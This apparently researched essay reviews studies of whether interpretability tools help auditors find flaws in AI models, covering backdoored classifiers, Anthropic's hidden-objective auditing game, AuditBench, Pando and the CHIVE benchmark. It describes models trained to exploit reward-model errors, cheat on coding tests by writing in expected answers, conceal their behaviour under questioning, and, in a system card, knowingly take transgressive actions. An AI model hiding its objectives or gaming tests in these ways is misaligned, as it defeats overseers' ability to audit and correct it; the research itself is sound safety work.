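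In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) trained an image classifier to contain 12 trojans, hidden rules that link a trigger to a wrong answer, so that they knew which faults there were to find. One trojan made the model more likely to label any picture containing a fork as a cicada. The researchers first tried 16 saliency methods on images that already contained a trigger. Most struggled to highlight the trigger better than a simple edge detector, which traces outlines in the image without using the model.

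They then tested tools that generate new images designed to provoke the wrong answer, and judged the tools by how well the images helped people identify the trigger. These tools did better, although they left much room for improvement. But to generate the images, someone had to know which answer was suspicious, such as "cicada", and a developer wouldn't know which of the model's 1,000 possible answers to investigate. The benchmark is good for ranking tools, but it doesn't measure how much a tool would add to a company's usual debugging.

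Even when a tool identifies real errors, people have to work out what the errors have in common. Slice discovery algorithms find groups of inputs on which a model performs badly, so that a developer can look at each group and name the problem. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), users who saw the same group of images came up with different hypotheses. A description that fit most of the images also didn't guarantee that the model would fail on other images of that kind. If a developer sees a group of mostly snowy photos and concludes that the model can't handle snow, she should test the model on new snowy photos before collecting more for training.

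### Other aids have passed similar tests

Experiments like these can detect a tool's benefit when it is large. With only 15 students, Idowu and colleagues found that experiment-tracking software could greatly reduce wrong answers.

*Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023) describes two further comparisons with similar designs, but the participants used a model's predictions rather than building models. In the first, fraud analysts judged whether online purchases were fraudulent. Explanations from LIME, SHAP and a third method did not improve their decisions compared with seeing only the model's score.

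The second study simulated the task of matching scientific papers to suitable reviewers. Participants who saw highlights from standard explanation methods made worse decisions than people who saw only the model's score, though most believed the highlights helped. A different aid, which highlighted similar passages in the two documents, led to better decisions than either. It gave people information about the task instead of explaining the model, which was apparently what they needed.

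Explanations do sometimes help on simpler problems. In Dinu and colleagues' Airbnb experiment, SHAP scores beat random ones. Im and colleagues mention an earlier study in which LIME significantly improved people's performance. One of its tasks, they note, used an artificial problem with just two variables, so there was little for people to overlook.

### What the older experiments imply for newer tools

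Recent studies have given people newer tools, but often without a comparison group that worked unaided. The tests of DECODE and SemanticLens had no such group. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), computer science students took part in six debugging sessions with models that make predictions through concepts people can name. In all four of their tasks, the students marked the concepts that seemed spurious, so it's unclear what they would have found with ordinary methods. Naqvi and colleagues gave SHAP to every participant, so their study had no unaided group either.

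The older results could suggest either that a tool like an NLA would help developers or that it would mislead them. Im and colleagues' participants had trouble working out what a heat map meant, and an NLA avoids that problem by producing sentences. But sentences are easy to accept without checking, even when they contain invented details. If Kaur and colleagues are right about satisficing, a developer may stop at the first fluent sentence that fits what she suspected.

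A trial could measure this by planting false but plausible sentences among the real NLA texts and counting how often developers act on them. It would need a comparison group without the NLA, since developers who read only transcripts can also settle on a wrong explanation too early. Controlled tests of these newer tools have mostly used AI agents as the investigators. An exception is an auditing game in which four teams of researchers searched a language model for a planted flaw.

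## Do interpretability tools help auditors find flaws planted in models?

Researchers know which flaw they planted in a model organism, so they can score every attempt to find it. They can also train dozens of model organisms, each with a different flaw, and have agents search each one repeatedly with different tools. Human investigators can search each model only once, because afterwards they know the answer.

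### Four teams and one hidden objective

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a game for human investigators. One group of researchers trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to seek high scores from reward models, which rate a chatbot's answers during training. They invented 52 mistakes that reward models supposedly make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate, and taught the chatbot about them through made-up documents. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these mistakes and never to reveal why. The chatbot also exploited the other five, which is good evidence that it had learned a general objective rather than 47 separate habits.

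Four other teams, who knew none of this, investigated the model. After a period of open exploration, the organisers told each team about one odd behaviour and asked for its root cause and for other behaviours with the same cause. The teams had different levels of access to the model and its training data. Three found the answer, and the one that failed was the only team that couldn't see any training data.

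The best-performing team found the crucial documents after one researcher had worked with an SAE for 90 minutes. The team gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the active features until it found one that responded to text about reward-model mistakes. Anthropic later found the same kind of documents just as well without the SAE, by using the same sentence as a query in a semantic search, which ranks documents by similarity of meaning.

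The SAE did better than search when the investigation started from a symptom. Searching the data for the model's chocolate omelette recipe returned only more recipes, but the features active while the model wrote that recipe included some about reward-model mistakes. Switching those features on and off showed that they helped cause the model to add chocolate. However, the people who ran this demonstration already knew the answer.

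The game can't show how much the interpretability tools contributed. The winning teams succeeded by finding the documents, and the SAE was only one way to find them. Separating the effect of the tools from the effect of data access would take several teams with both, several with only one, and several with neither. Even the apparent effect of data access rests on one team's failure. If access made no difference and one of the four teams was going to fail, there would be a one-in-four chance that it was the team without data. Anthropic itself advises against drawing strong conclusions from comparisons between the teams.

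Trenton Bricken and colleagues (2025) then replaced the human teams with investigator agents. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, these agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the flawed model, but failed with one trained on text without the invented documents. This adds to the suspicion that the SAE was mostly helping investigators search the training data.

### AuditBench: 56 models and 13 sets of tools

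A tool could do well on one flaw by luck. For AuditBench, released in February 2026, Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. One model flatters every user, another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another cheats on impossible coding problems by writing the expected test answers into its code.

Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways and hid it in two ways, which produced four models per behaviour. They trained half the models on chat transcripts that showed the behaviour, and the other half on 40,000 invented documents that described it. After this training, the transcript models confessed on about 9% of test prompts and the document models on 51%, so the researchers trained every model to conceal its behaviour. In the weaker version, the model learned to imitate evasive replies. The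 stronger version used a method called KTO, which also penalised examples of confessing.

The investigator agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could chat with the target in all 13 configurations, and in 12 of them it also had an extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submitted ten guesses, and another model judged whether any of them described the planted behaviour. With 16 runs for each target in each configuration, there were 11,648 investigations in total.

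Three of the black-box tools changed how the agent could prompt the target. With prefilling, the agent wrote the start of the target's reply. With user sampling, it had the target write the user's next message, and with text completion, it had the target continue text with no chat format. Each also had a version in which a helper model wrote a large batch of varied prompts.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Agent found the behaviour |
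|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion | 34.5–35.0% |
| Prefilling with a helper | 51.6% |
| User sampling with a helper | 53.2% |
| Text completion with a helper | 58.0% |
| Honesty steering (white-box) | 22.3% |

The five white-box tools were honesty steering, steering towards confession, an SAE, activation oracles and the logit lens, which translates activations from partway through the network into the words they would predict. Their average effect depended on how the researchers trained the target model.

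| How the researchers planted the flaw | Concealment training | Average effect of white-box tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | +6.7 points (from 40.2% to 46.9%) |
| Transcripts | Weaker | Less than 1 point either way |
| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 points |
| Transcripts | Stronger | −3.8 points |

The gain of 6.7 points is an average over five tools whose results differed widely. Honesty steering lowered success on those models by 11 points, so the other four must have raised it by about 11 points on average. Activation oracles and steering towards confession did best, while the SAE and the logit lens helped little. A developer with a similar model could get more than the average gain by choosing one good white-box tool.

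But there were only 14 models of each type, so a single behaviour can move the results a lot. One model expresses scepticism about AI regulation. On the document version with weaker concealment, the agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with the SAE and 14 with activation oracles. This model accounts for almost 6 percentage points of the oracles' average gain on this type of target. With two of the black-box tools with helpers, the agent found the same behaviour in 15 of 16 runs.

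Sheshadri and colleagues had also tuned their tools on this behaviour and five others, using models with the weaker concealment training. This may have given the white-box tools a small advantage there. Tuning can't be the whole explanation, though, because the researchers also tuned the tools on transcript models and saw almost no gain.

The success rate for text completion, 58.0% overall, varied just as much by type of model. It was 86.6% and 82.6% on the two kinds of document model and averaged about 31% on transcript models. A model trained on thousands of documents about its own flaw may well produce another one when it continues raw text. Models with natural flaws have rarely been trained on 40,000 documents describing them, so text completion, the best black-box tool, probably owes some of its lead to how the researchers built the models.

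Another problem with the comparison between white-box and black-box tools is that the black-box tools had a helper. The helper, also Claude Haiku 4.5, could write 100 prompts at once, and the agent could give it a hint about what to look for. The SAE, logit lens and activation oracle tools could only return readings from the same 50 prompts. Without the helper, the three black-box tools did no better than chat, so the helper was responsible for roughly 17 to 23 points. AuditBench therefore shows that black-box tools with a helper beat white-box tools without one. To isolate the effect of access to the model's internals, researchers would have to give an activation oracle a helper too.

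### The tool-to-agent gap

Some tools did poorly when the agent used them but did well when tested without it. In this separate test, Sheshadri and colleagues ran each tool on a fixed set of prompts and asked a language model whether the output contained strong evidence of the planted behaviour. The test took little compute, and they used tests like it to choose settings for their tools. But good evidence didn't always raise the agent's success rate, for three reasons.

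One problem is that the agent uses the tool too little or uses it badly. It never tried text completion in two-thirds of the runs where it had that tool without a helper. When it had prefilling, it often made the target begin with words the target would probably have chosen anyway, which defeats the purpose.

Noisy output also distracts the agent from methods that work. A target under honesty steering often admits to faults it doesn't have, and the agent then uses part of its limited run investigating them. Agents also questioned the target themselves about a third as often when they read summaries of its conversations with Petri, an automated black-box auditor, as when they had chat alone. With Petri, the agent found the model that withholds information to protect animals in 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 without it.

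Finally, the agent may see the evidence and fail to form the right hypothesis. On the model that cheats at coding tests, the SAE showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. Someone who knew about the cheating would recognise the clue at once, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and never checked whether the model was writing the test answers into its code.

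All three problems also affect black-box tools, so the gap isn't specific to interpretability. But because of it, toolmakers can't establish uplift by showing that their tool's output contains the answer. People can miss such evidence too, as some of Im and colleagues' participants did with the ideal heat maps. A more capable agent than Haiku 4.5 might use more of the evidence, but it would probably also find more flaws through chat alone, so the uplift could grow or shrink.

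### Pando: comparing the tools with a request for reasons

AuditBench varied how well its models hid their flaws. *Pando*, released in April 2026, has more precise control over what its models reveal about themselves. Zhong and colleagues trained 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, to answer yes-or-no questions according to hidden rules. The models gave true reasons for their answers, false reasons or none. One group was given ten facts about a car, such as its colour and horsepower, and answered whether to buy it. Each model's rule depended on one to four of those facts.

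GPT-5.1 guessed the rule from ten of the target model's answers and the output of a single tool. GPT-4.1 then applied the guess to 90 new inputs. The simplest black-box aid was to start the target model's reply with its answer and the word "because", then let it finish the sentence.

| Information added to the ten answers | No reasons | True reasons | False reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
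| The model's stated reason | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| SAE features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

The gradients measure how sensitive the model's preference for "yes" over "no" is to each fact. Relevance patching is a more elaborate gradient method. Both beat having no tool in all three set-ups, but when the models gave true reasons, asking for the reason worked better. The gradient methods improved on prompting only when the reasons were missing or false. In those set-ups, relevance patching beat the better black-box method by 3.3 and 3.7 points. SAEs and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit in any set-up.

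Zhong and colleagues also tried a program that searched for decision trees consistent with the ten answers and let them vote on each new input. It used neither a language model nor the target's internals. It scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% in the three set-ups, about as well as gradients. With false reasons, it came within 0.2 points of relevance patching. The program had an unfair advantage, because it assumed that the hidden rule was a decision tree, which a developer wouldn't know. Still, its success suggests that GPT-5.1 was missing much of the information in the ten answers, and that an investigator could match some white-box gains by analysing the same data better.

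To find out why most white-box tools failed, Zhong and colleagues studied the importance scores that each tool gave to five of the facts about a car, across 80 models. They asked how much of the variation in the scores depended on which fact it was, what value it had, and whether the model's hidden rule used it. The share due to the rule is the improvement in fit from adding that last piece of information:

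$$\Delta R^2_{\text{rule}} = R^2(\text{fact, value, in rule}) - R^2(\text{fact, value})$$

This share was 56% for relevance patching, 19% for gradients, and under 3% for the logit lens and every SAE method in the analysis. Almost half the variation in the logit lens scores depended on which fact was being scored. If colour gets a high score in every model, including those that don't use colour, the score shows that the model encodes colour but not that colour affects its decision. Gradient methods avoid this problem because they start from the decision and work back to its causes.

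This explanation covers the logit lens and the SAEs better than circuit tracing, which the analysis left out. The SAEs may also have been at a disadvantage because they came from a ready-made collection for Google's Gemma 2 models and may have had no features for rules that Zhong and colleagues added later.

Even relevance patching helped investigators name the facts behind a model's answers much more than it helped them predict those answers. When models gave no reasons, it raised the score for naming the right facts from 61.6% to 78.4%, but raised prediction accuracy by only 4.7 points. To predict answers, investigators also had to work out how the facts combined and where each cut-off lay, such as the horsepower above which the answer changed. When rules used four facts, relevance patching raised the naming score by 22.7 points, but no method predicted the model's answers correctly much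 more than 60% of the time.

The advantage also depended on how many answers the investigator had. With three answers instead of ten, relevance patching led by about 10 points where reasons were missing or false, and the lead narrowed as the number of answers grew. Someone debugging a language model can usually collect far more than ten answers at almost no cost, so the method would be more useful for a fault that appears only once in thousands of long, expensive runs.

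Better engineering of the investigator added little. Zhong and colleagues had a coding agent try 78 ways to improve it over about 25 hours, for about $600. The best version beat relevance patching by only 1 to 2 points.

### Natural language autoencoders and the hidden objective

None of these studies tested NLAs. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave them to agents playing the reward-model game. The team used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the investigator because it didn't know about the original game. Agents received different combinations of chat, an NLA, an SAE and a search tool for the training data. An agent won if its report established that the target knew its odd habits exploited documented mistakes in reward models.

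Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, agents with an NLA won 12% to 15% of the time, while agents without one won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the target to add chocolate to a recipe, ran the NLA over the reply and found text that described the habit as a known bias of reward models. The result is impressive because the human team without data had failed at this task, but the agents with NLAs still lost at least 85% of the time.

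NLAs also helped agents that could search all the training data, but not agents that could search only the pretraining data, the text from the first stage of training. The pretraining data contained the invented documents, and these agents often found them almost immediately by searching for "reward model". The researchers describe the NLA as almost a distraction in that condition. The agents with less data did better, because agents with all the data assumed the fault came from later training and mostly searched there. Telling them to search the pretraining data as well might have been a much easier improvement than training an NLA.

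NLAs also didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours agents found. They mainly helped agents connect a behaviour they had already noticed to its cause. The SAE, trained on general text this time, didn't reliably help in any condition. It showed features for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea of a reward model's bias.

Three choices by the researchers probably favoured the NLA. One was to read activations from a layer just before the middle of the network, where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained on a later layer often mentioned particular biases but didn't mention reward models. An auditor who didn't know the answer would have had to guess the layer or train several NLAs.

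They also changed the grading rules because the grader from Bricken and colleagues' study gave too little credit to reports that relied on the model's internals. They added a clause to credit such evidence, then adjusted the rules until the grader's marks agreed with their own on 22 reports. The change seems reasonable, since an agent without training data can't cite any. But it mostly benefits agents with white-box tools, and a rule written before anyone saw the reports would have been safer.

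The third choice was to start both of the NLA's models as copies of the flawed model, whose weights the invented documents had already influenced. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that training the NLA drew out this hidden information. If so, some of the useful text could have come from information about reward models already in the NLA's weights rather than from the activation it was reading. A dummy NLA like the one described earlier would help settle this. If it mentioned reward-model bias just as often, developers might get the same benefit without reading any activations, by retraining a copy of the flawed model to talk more freely.

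The main limit of this result is that it comes from one flawed model. Repeating the investigation shows how reliably the agents find this model's flaw, but not how well they would do on another model. If repeated runs on the same model have a correlation of 0.5, as assumed earlier, even infinitely many runs would provide only as much information as two independent cases. Nobody has yet reported a test of NLAs on a set of models as varied as AuditBench.

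### How much do planted flaws resemble natural ones?

Researchers usually plant a flaw by briefly training a finished model on one topic, which can leave unusually clear traces in the activations. Natural flaws tend to emerge from long training on large, varied datasets, so they may be harder to detect.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the planting method matters. They trained 61 small models to have one of three harmless behaviours: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in any military discussion. They adjusted the training so that each behaviour appeared about equally often whichever method they used. They then tried to detect the behaviours with activation oracles, steering and two kinds of lens.

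Detection still varied greatly with the method used to plant the flaw. In the most realistic method, the researchers worked the behaviour into the preference data from the model's original training, rather than adding it to the finished model. These models were the hardest or second hardest to read with activation oracles and steering in nearly every comparison. The researchers also trained fresh models on the replies of flawed ones, which passed on the behaviour without the artificial training data. Activation oracles identified the behaviour in these copies 16% of the time, compared with 41% in models that learned it directly.

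Many published scores for white-box tools are therefore probably higher than the tools would get on natural flaws. It's unclear whether uplift would also be lower, because a flaw that is harder to read with these tools may also be harder to find by prompting. Szablewski and colleagues also got their best results when a tool could compare the flawed model with the original, which outside auditors often don't have. Developers usually have earlier checkpoints, but those may already contain the flaw.

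Extra training can also damage a model and distort the comparison between prompting and white-box tools. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, retested some of Pando's models and found that their general chat quality had fallen to about 86% of the original model's. A model that had learned to answer only "yes" or "no" could not give a reason when asked for one. A commercial chatbot would at least try, so tests on these models probably understate how well prompting would work in practice and overstate how useful white-box tools would be.

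Other damage may make white-box tools perform worse. Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of the Pando models with a gentler method, which taught them to prefer one answer over another. The logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities recovered most. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that some of the logit lens's poor results were due to damage to the models.

Wang and colleagues then built 163 models with more realistic medical biases. Some diagnosed rheumatoid arthritis too readily in women, while others recommended aggressive treatment for the young or chose low doses for Asian patients. An investigator agent tried to identify each bias, with or without white-box tools. All three tools tested helped it identify the racial bias, but honesty steering lowered its score for the age bias by 0.21 on a five-point scale. Prompting alone worked best on models whose written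 reasoning often mentioned the bias.

Damage to a model also had no simple relationship with how easily its flaw could be detected. A white-box lens picked up more of the racial bias in models that kept more of their medical knowledge, but less of the gender bias in models that were better chatbots. Researchers therefore can't correct an existing benchmark by assuming that realism always makes flaws harder, or always easier, for a tool to detect.

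The rules of these auditing games also differ from ordinary development. AuditBench's agent could rely on every target having a planted behaviour, and it could be wrong nine times out of ten without losing a point. A developer doesn't know whether there is a hidden flaw to find, and she may lose days to each wrong guess. The test would be more realistic if it included some models without planted flaws and deducted points for false alarms. These changes could also alter the ranking of tools, since those that produce many false leads would score lower. According to *Would this change your answer?*, it is unclear whether tools that help find planted behaviours give the same help with natural ones.

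Sheshadri and colleagues, who built AuditBench, used a language model to scan 11,060 investigation transcripts for problems they hadn't planted. They found that some target models finished a reply and then went on to write the user's next message. They traced this to a bug in the data for the stronger concealment training, where about 11% of the examples had a user's message in place of the model's reply. They corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated their experiments. In the worst affected model, the share of replies flagged for the fault fell from 66.3% to 0.6%. They describe finding the cause by examining transcripts and training data, and mention no white-box tool. But this flaw was easier to find than most of the ones they had planted, because anyone who read an affected reply could see it.

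## Do the tools help explain behaviour that nobody planted?

Auditing games test tools on flaws that researchers planted. Tests on behaviour that nobody planted are rarer, because there are no known answers to score the tools against. CHIVE, the automated system from *Would this change your answer?*, produces those answers afterwards by editing the prompt and measuring whether the behaviour changes. Adam Karvonen, Euan Ong, Subhash Kantamneni and Samuel Marks released it in August 2026 and used it to test activation oracles, NLAs and SAEs. All four had worked on activation oracles and three on NLAs, so they had little reason to hope for a negative result.

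### From an odd reply to its cause

For these tests, the team started with 4,714 prompts, mostly from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. The model under study answered each prompt 30 times. Claude Opus 4.6 read the replies, rated how unexpected their behaviour was from 1 to 5, and kept any behaviour that scored at least 3 and appeared in at least 30% of the replies. It also wrote a yes-or-no question for recognising the behaviour in a single reply. That question stayed fixed, so the investigator couldn't redefine the behaviour to suit a theory.

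An investigator agent, also running on Opus 4.6, runs 5 to 15 experiments to look for the cause. In each one it edits the prompt and collects 30 new replies, and a separate model counts how many show the behaviour. A judge model then scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation. The team kept only investigations that averaged at least 8 out of 10 over five of these scores. Each investigation cost about $1.90 in API fees, excluding the cost of running the model under study.

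In one investigation, researchers asked Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, to explain an animation script. The script contained a function called `randomNum(max, min)`, which returns `Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min`. `Math.random()` gives a fraction from 0 up to, but not including, 1. For `randomNum(10, 2)`, the function multiplies that fraction by 10, rounds down to a whole number from 0 to 9, and adds 2. The result is between 2 and 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It got the range wrong in 26 of 30 replies.

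| Change to the prompt | Replies with the wrong range (approximate) |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Rename `max` and `min` to `a` and `b` | 3% |
| Rename them to `multiplier` and `offset` | 10% |
| Rename them to `upper` and `lower` | 57% |
| Rename only `max`, to `a` | 17% |
| Rename only `min`, to `offset` | 7% |
| Show the function without the rest of the script | 93% |
| Add a comment explaining what the parameters do | 73% |
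| Ask Gemma to look for bugs | 43% |

Gemma made errors when the script used `max` and `min` together as parameter names. The pair suggests the limits of a range, and Gemma usually interpreted them that way, contrary to the arithmetic, even when a comment explained what the parameters did. Either name alone caused few errors, and the rest of the script made almost no difference.

### Scoring an explanation by its predictions

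Researchers usually don't know the true cause of a model's behaviour, but they can check whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model would do with a different input, a property called counterfactual simulatability. Someone who has learned that the parameter names mislead Gemma should predict that renaming them will remove the error and that deleting the rest of the script won't. If they had heard instead that Gemma is bad at arithmetic, they would wrongly expect renaming to make no difference. Im, Andreas and Zhou ran an earlier test of this kind when they showed people the blurred images.

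The CHIVE team used measured outcomes as the answer key rather than the agent's written explanations, because many of those explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong. Each investigation supplied up to four claims that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counted as true if the edit had changed the rate by at least 50 points and false if the change was at most 15. The team left out edits with effects in between. The false claims are plausible, because the investigator had thought those edits worth testing.

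The team then removed claims that described a vague mechanism, relied on an edit that changed several things at once, or had results that didn't repeat. That left 1,294 claims about Gemma 3 27B and 1,497 about Qwen3-8B, a smaller open model. Since each investigation supplies at most four claims, the Gemma set covers at least 324 behaviours. AuditBench had 14, so luck with a single behaviour matters much less here.

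### No tool beat the transcript

The predictor was an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. It read the original transcript and one claim, then gave the probability that the claim was true. In some runs it could make up to five calls to one interpretability tool. With an activation oracle, it could ask a question about any passage. With an NLA or an SAE, it could choose up to 32 tokens per call and get the NLA's description or the SAE features at each. The agent wasn't allowed to edit the prompt or the activations, because that would have come close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict.

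The scores below are for the Gemma claims. They include repeats that used models from two other companies as the predictor. Each score is the chance that the predictor rated a random true claim as more likely than a random false one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

| What the predictor had | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
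| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor's score. Gemini did much worse with the NLA, losing almost half of its lead over guessing.

With Opus 4.8, the team also varied the number of calls from 2 to 10 and the number of tokens per call from 16 to 64. The difference from the transcript-only score ranged from −0.012 to +0.004, and every 95% interval included zero. (At the main settings, the NLA's difference is −0.012 in this analysis but −0.006 when calculated from the table. Both are tiny.) With this many claims, the intervals probably extend 0.01 to 0.025 on either side of the estimate, so the test could have missed a small benefit but probably not a large one.

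The team tried several ways to improve the tools' results. It rewrote the instructions by hand, then had Claude Fable 5 optimise the prompts and settings for each tool overnight. It trained extra oracles for Qwen3-8B. For short transcripts, it gave the predictor the NLA text for every token, in case the agent had been choosing the wrong ones. None of this helped, and no tool beat the transcript on the Qwen3-8B claims either. When Qwen3-8B wrote out its reasoning before answering, the transcript-only score rose to 0.87, and no tool improved on it.

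A null result would mean little if the transcript already revealed everything predictable. Nobody knows the highest achievable score, since some edits may have unforeseeable effects. But there was probably some room for improvement, because two models that the team trained on CHIVE data to predict how edits would change their own behaviour beat Opus 4.8 with the transcript on the full set of claims, before filtering. Qwen3-8B beat it by 0.015 (interval 0.002 to 0.027), and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B beat it by 0.033 (0.021 to 0.044). On the filtered claims, neither was clearly ahead.

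This extra accuracy probably didn't come from special access to the models' own internals. When the team trained Llama 3.1 8B on the same data about Qwen3-8B, Llama predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did. Both models seem to have learned Qwen's habits from thousands of examples of its behaviour, which is a black-box method.

### Why the readings didn't help

The tools' output nearly always mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. The team took 479 true claims that a feature caused a behaviour, and had a language model search the NLA texts for statements of that causal link. It found such a statement for only 3 claims (0.6%). When it searched the texts from every token, instead of only the tokens the predictor had chosen, this rose to 1.2%.

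NLA texts contained weaker clues supporting the proposed link for 47% of the true claims, but also for 30% of the false ones. By itself, such a clue would raise the belief that an edit matters from 50% to about 61%. But most of the clues repeated what the transcript already showed, and adding them to the transcript-only prediction improved its score by only 0.001. Zhong and colleagues' bound implies that such repetition can't help an ideal predictor.

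The predictor, Opus 4.8, did use the readings. With the NLA, it changed its yes-or-no answer on 16% of true claims and 10% of false ones, usually to "this edit has no effect". Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones. The NLA mostly made Opus 4.8 more likely to reject claims, perhaps because it searched the texts for a causal link and found none.

Individual readings could still be useful. One user pasted code that a program had reconstructed from compiled software, and Gemma wrongly described the expression `*&a5` as a trick to prevent compiler optimisation. Seeing only the transcript, the predictor thought the surrounding code had prompted this answer. The NLA texts repeatedly mentioned compiler optimisation but never reconstructed code, which suggested that Gemma had memorised the association. The predictor raised its estimate that Gemma would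 make the same mistake with the expression on its own from 25% to 72%, and Gemma did make it.

In another case, a user asked about streamers' goals on Twitch without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up "xqc", a channel name it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. Because the NLA texts described famous streamers, and xQc is one, the predictor predicted that changing the default wouldn't matter. Without the NLA, the predictor had found that the name appeared nowhere else in the prompt and had leaned towards the correct answer.

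The causal link may be missing from the activations, or the tools may fail to put it into words. These problems call for different remedies. A later experiment in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) suggests that the tools fail in this way at least sometimes. Two open models answered multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt, and each model was run again without the hint to check whether the hint had caused its answer. A probe could detect from the activations whether it had. The NLA texts never mentioned the hint, and language models that read them could recover little about whether it had caused the answer. An activation oracle and the logit lens did no better, although the oracle received only a generic request to describe the text.

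The probe had an advantage because it was trained on labelled examples for this one question, which a developer could do only if she already suspected the hint. But the result gives toolmakers a reason to work on how their tools turn activations into text. The CHIVE paper, for instance, proposes training the tools on its experiments.

### Are these the right behaviours to test?

A developer can answer CHIVE's questions without an interpretability tool by running the edited prompt and seeing what happens. The team acknowledges this and treats the test as a proxy for cases where nobody can check the answer. Being able to run the prompt also makes CHIVE itself an easy black-box alternative to the tools for behaviours like Gemma's coding error.

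In a comment on *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, the forum post that announced the result, Marks called CHIVE a fair test and said the outcome had lowered his opinion of the tools. But he had always expected them to be most useful for questions that prompting can't settle. For example, a model might refrain from seriously harming someone only because it has guessed that it is being tested. Researchers would struggle to check this by making the test more realistic, because it is very hard to build a convincing scenario in which a model could kill someone. A model might also knowingly give answers with flaws too subtle for people to notice.

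CHIVE also leaves out rare faults. Its screening step discards behaviours that appear in fewer than 30% of replies, so it would have missed the chatbot that answered one English prompt in 500 in Portuguese. Measuring how an edit affects such a rare fault could take thousands of replies per experiment. A tool that could detect the fault from one reply would therefore save many more replies there than it could in CHIVE.

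CHIVE's behaviours are also fairly simple, such as coding mistakes and odd choices in short stories. The team suggests that models may have clearer internal representations of more sophisticated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader. Another commenter suspected that many of CHIVE's behaviours are habits absorbed from training data, with little reasoning behind them for a tool to detect. For example, Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14. It picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 replies when that show came first, but in only 4 when it came last. In its written reasoning, the model attributed its choice to the show's popularity.

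The same commenter asked whether the tools did more harm by misleading the predictor or by missing the cause. The CHIVE scores combine the two effects. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) separates them by measuring how much the right explanation improves a prediction and how much a misleading one worsens it.

The ban on editing activations excluded a class of methods. Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, cite the null result and try one. They asked two open models to judge ethical dilemmas, with or without a user's suggestion that the dilemma's author was in the wrong. One model's accuracy fell from 72.3% to 62.5% with the suggestion, yet it acknowledged the suggestion in only 113 of 500 replies, based on keyword searches. The researchers then copied activations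 from one version of the run into the other, at the question and at tokens such as line breaks and punctuation. This removed 16% to 19% of the difference between the two versions' next-word predictions, far more than copying the same number of randomly chosen activations.

The method can show where in the network an unacknowledged suggestion takes effect, which nobody could learn from a transcript. But the researchers already knew about the suggestion and had run the model both with and without it. They didn't test whether knowing this location helps anyone predict or fix anything.

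Toolmakers often argue that their tools are best at suggesting hypotheses, which other methods can then check. The CHIVE team tested this on four published NLA cases, including the language switching in Opus 4.6. The team described each behaviour, without the cause, to two older Claude models that couldn't have seen the NLA paper, and asked each model ten times for five possible causes. In every case, the cause the NLA had pointed to was among the first three guesses at least six times out of ten. For the language switching, Claude Opus 4.1 put the faulty training pairs first nine times out of ten, and Opus 4.5 did so three times.

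The people who wrote the descriptions knew the answers, which may have made guessing easier. A list of five guesses doesn't tell a developer which one is right, but it does suggest what to check. So the language-switching case is weaker evidence that the tools helped if another model could have suggested within seconds that the developer search for mismatched pairs.

### Readings in system cards

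Companies often use white-box tools to make claims about what a model knew or believed. For example, Anthropic reports in its system card for Mythos 5 that the model sometimes takes reckless actions and, according to interpretability analyses, is aware at the time that they are transgressive. CHIVE doesn't test claims like this. The model may well represent its actions as forbidden, and finding that out could be valuable in itself.

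Readers also need to know how much of the conclusion came from the tool. If the model wrote "I'm not supposed to do this" in its reasoning, anyone with the transcript could have reached the same conclusion. The CHIVE team, most of whom work at Anthropic, writes in its summary of *Would this change your answer?* that most system-card case studies lack a comparison with someone who read only the transcript. Without that comparison, the team says, readers generally can't tell how much evidence the tools added.

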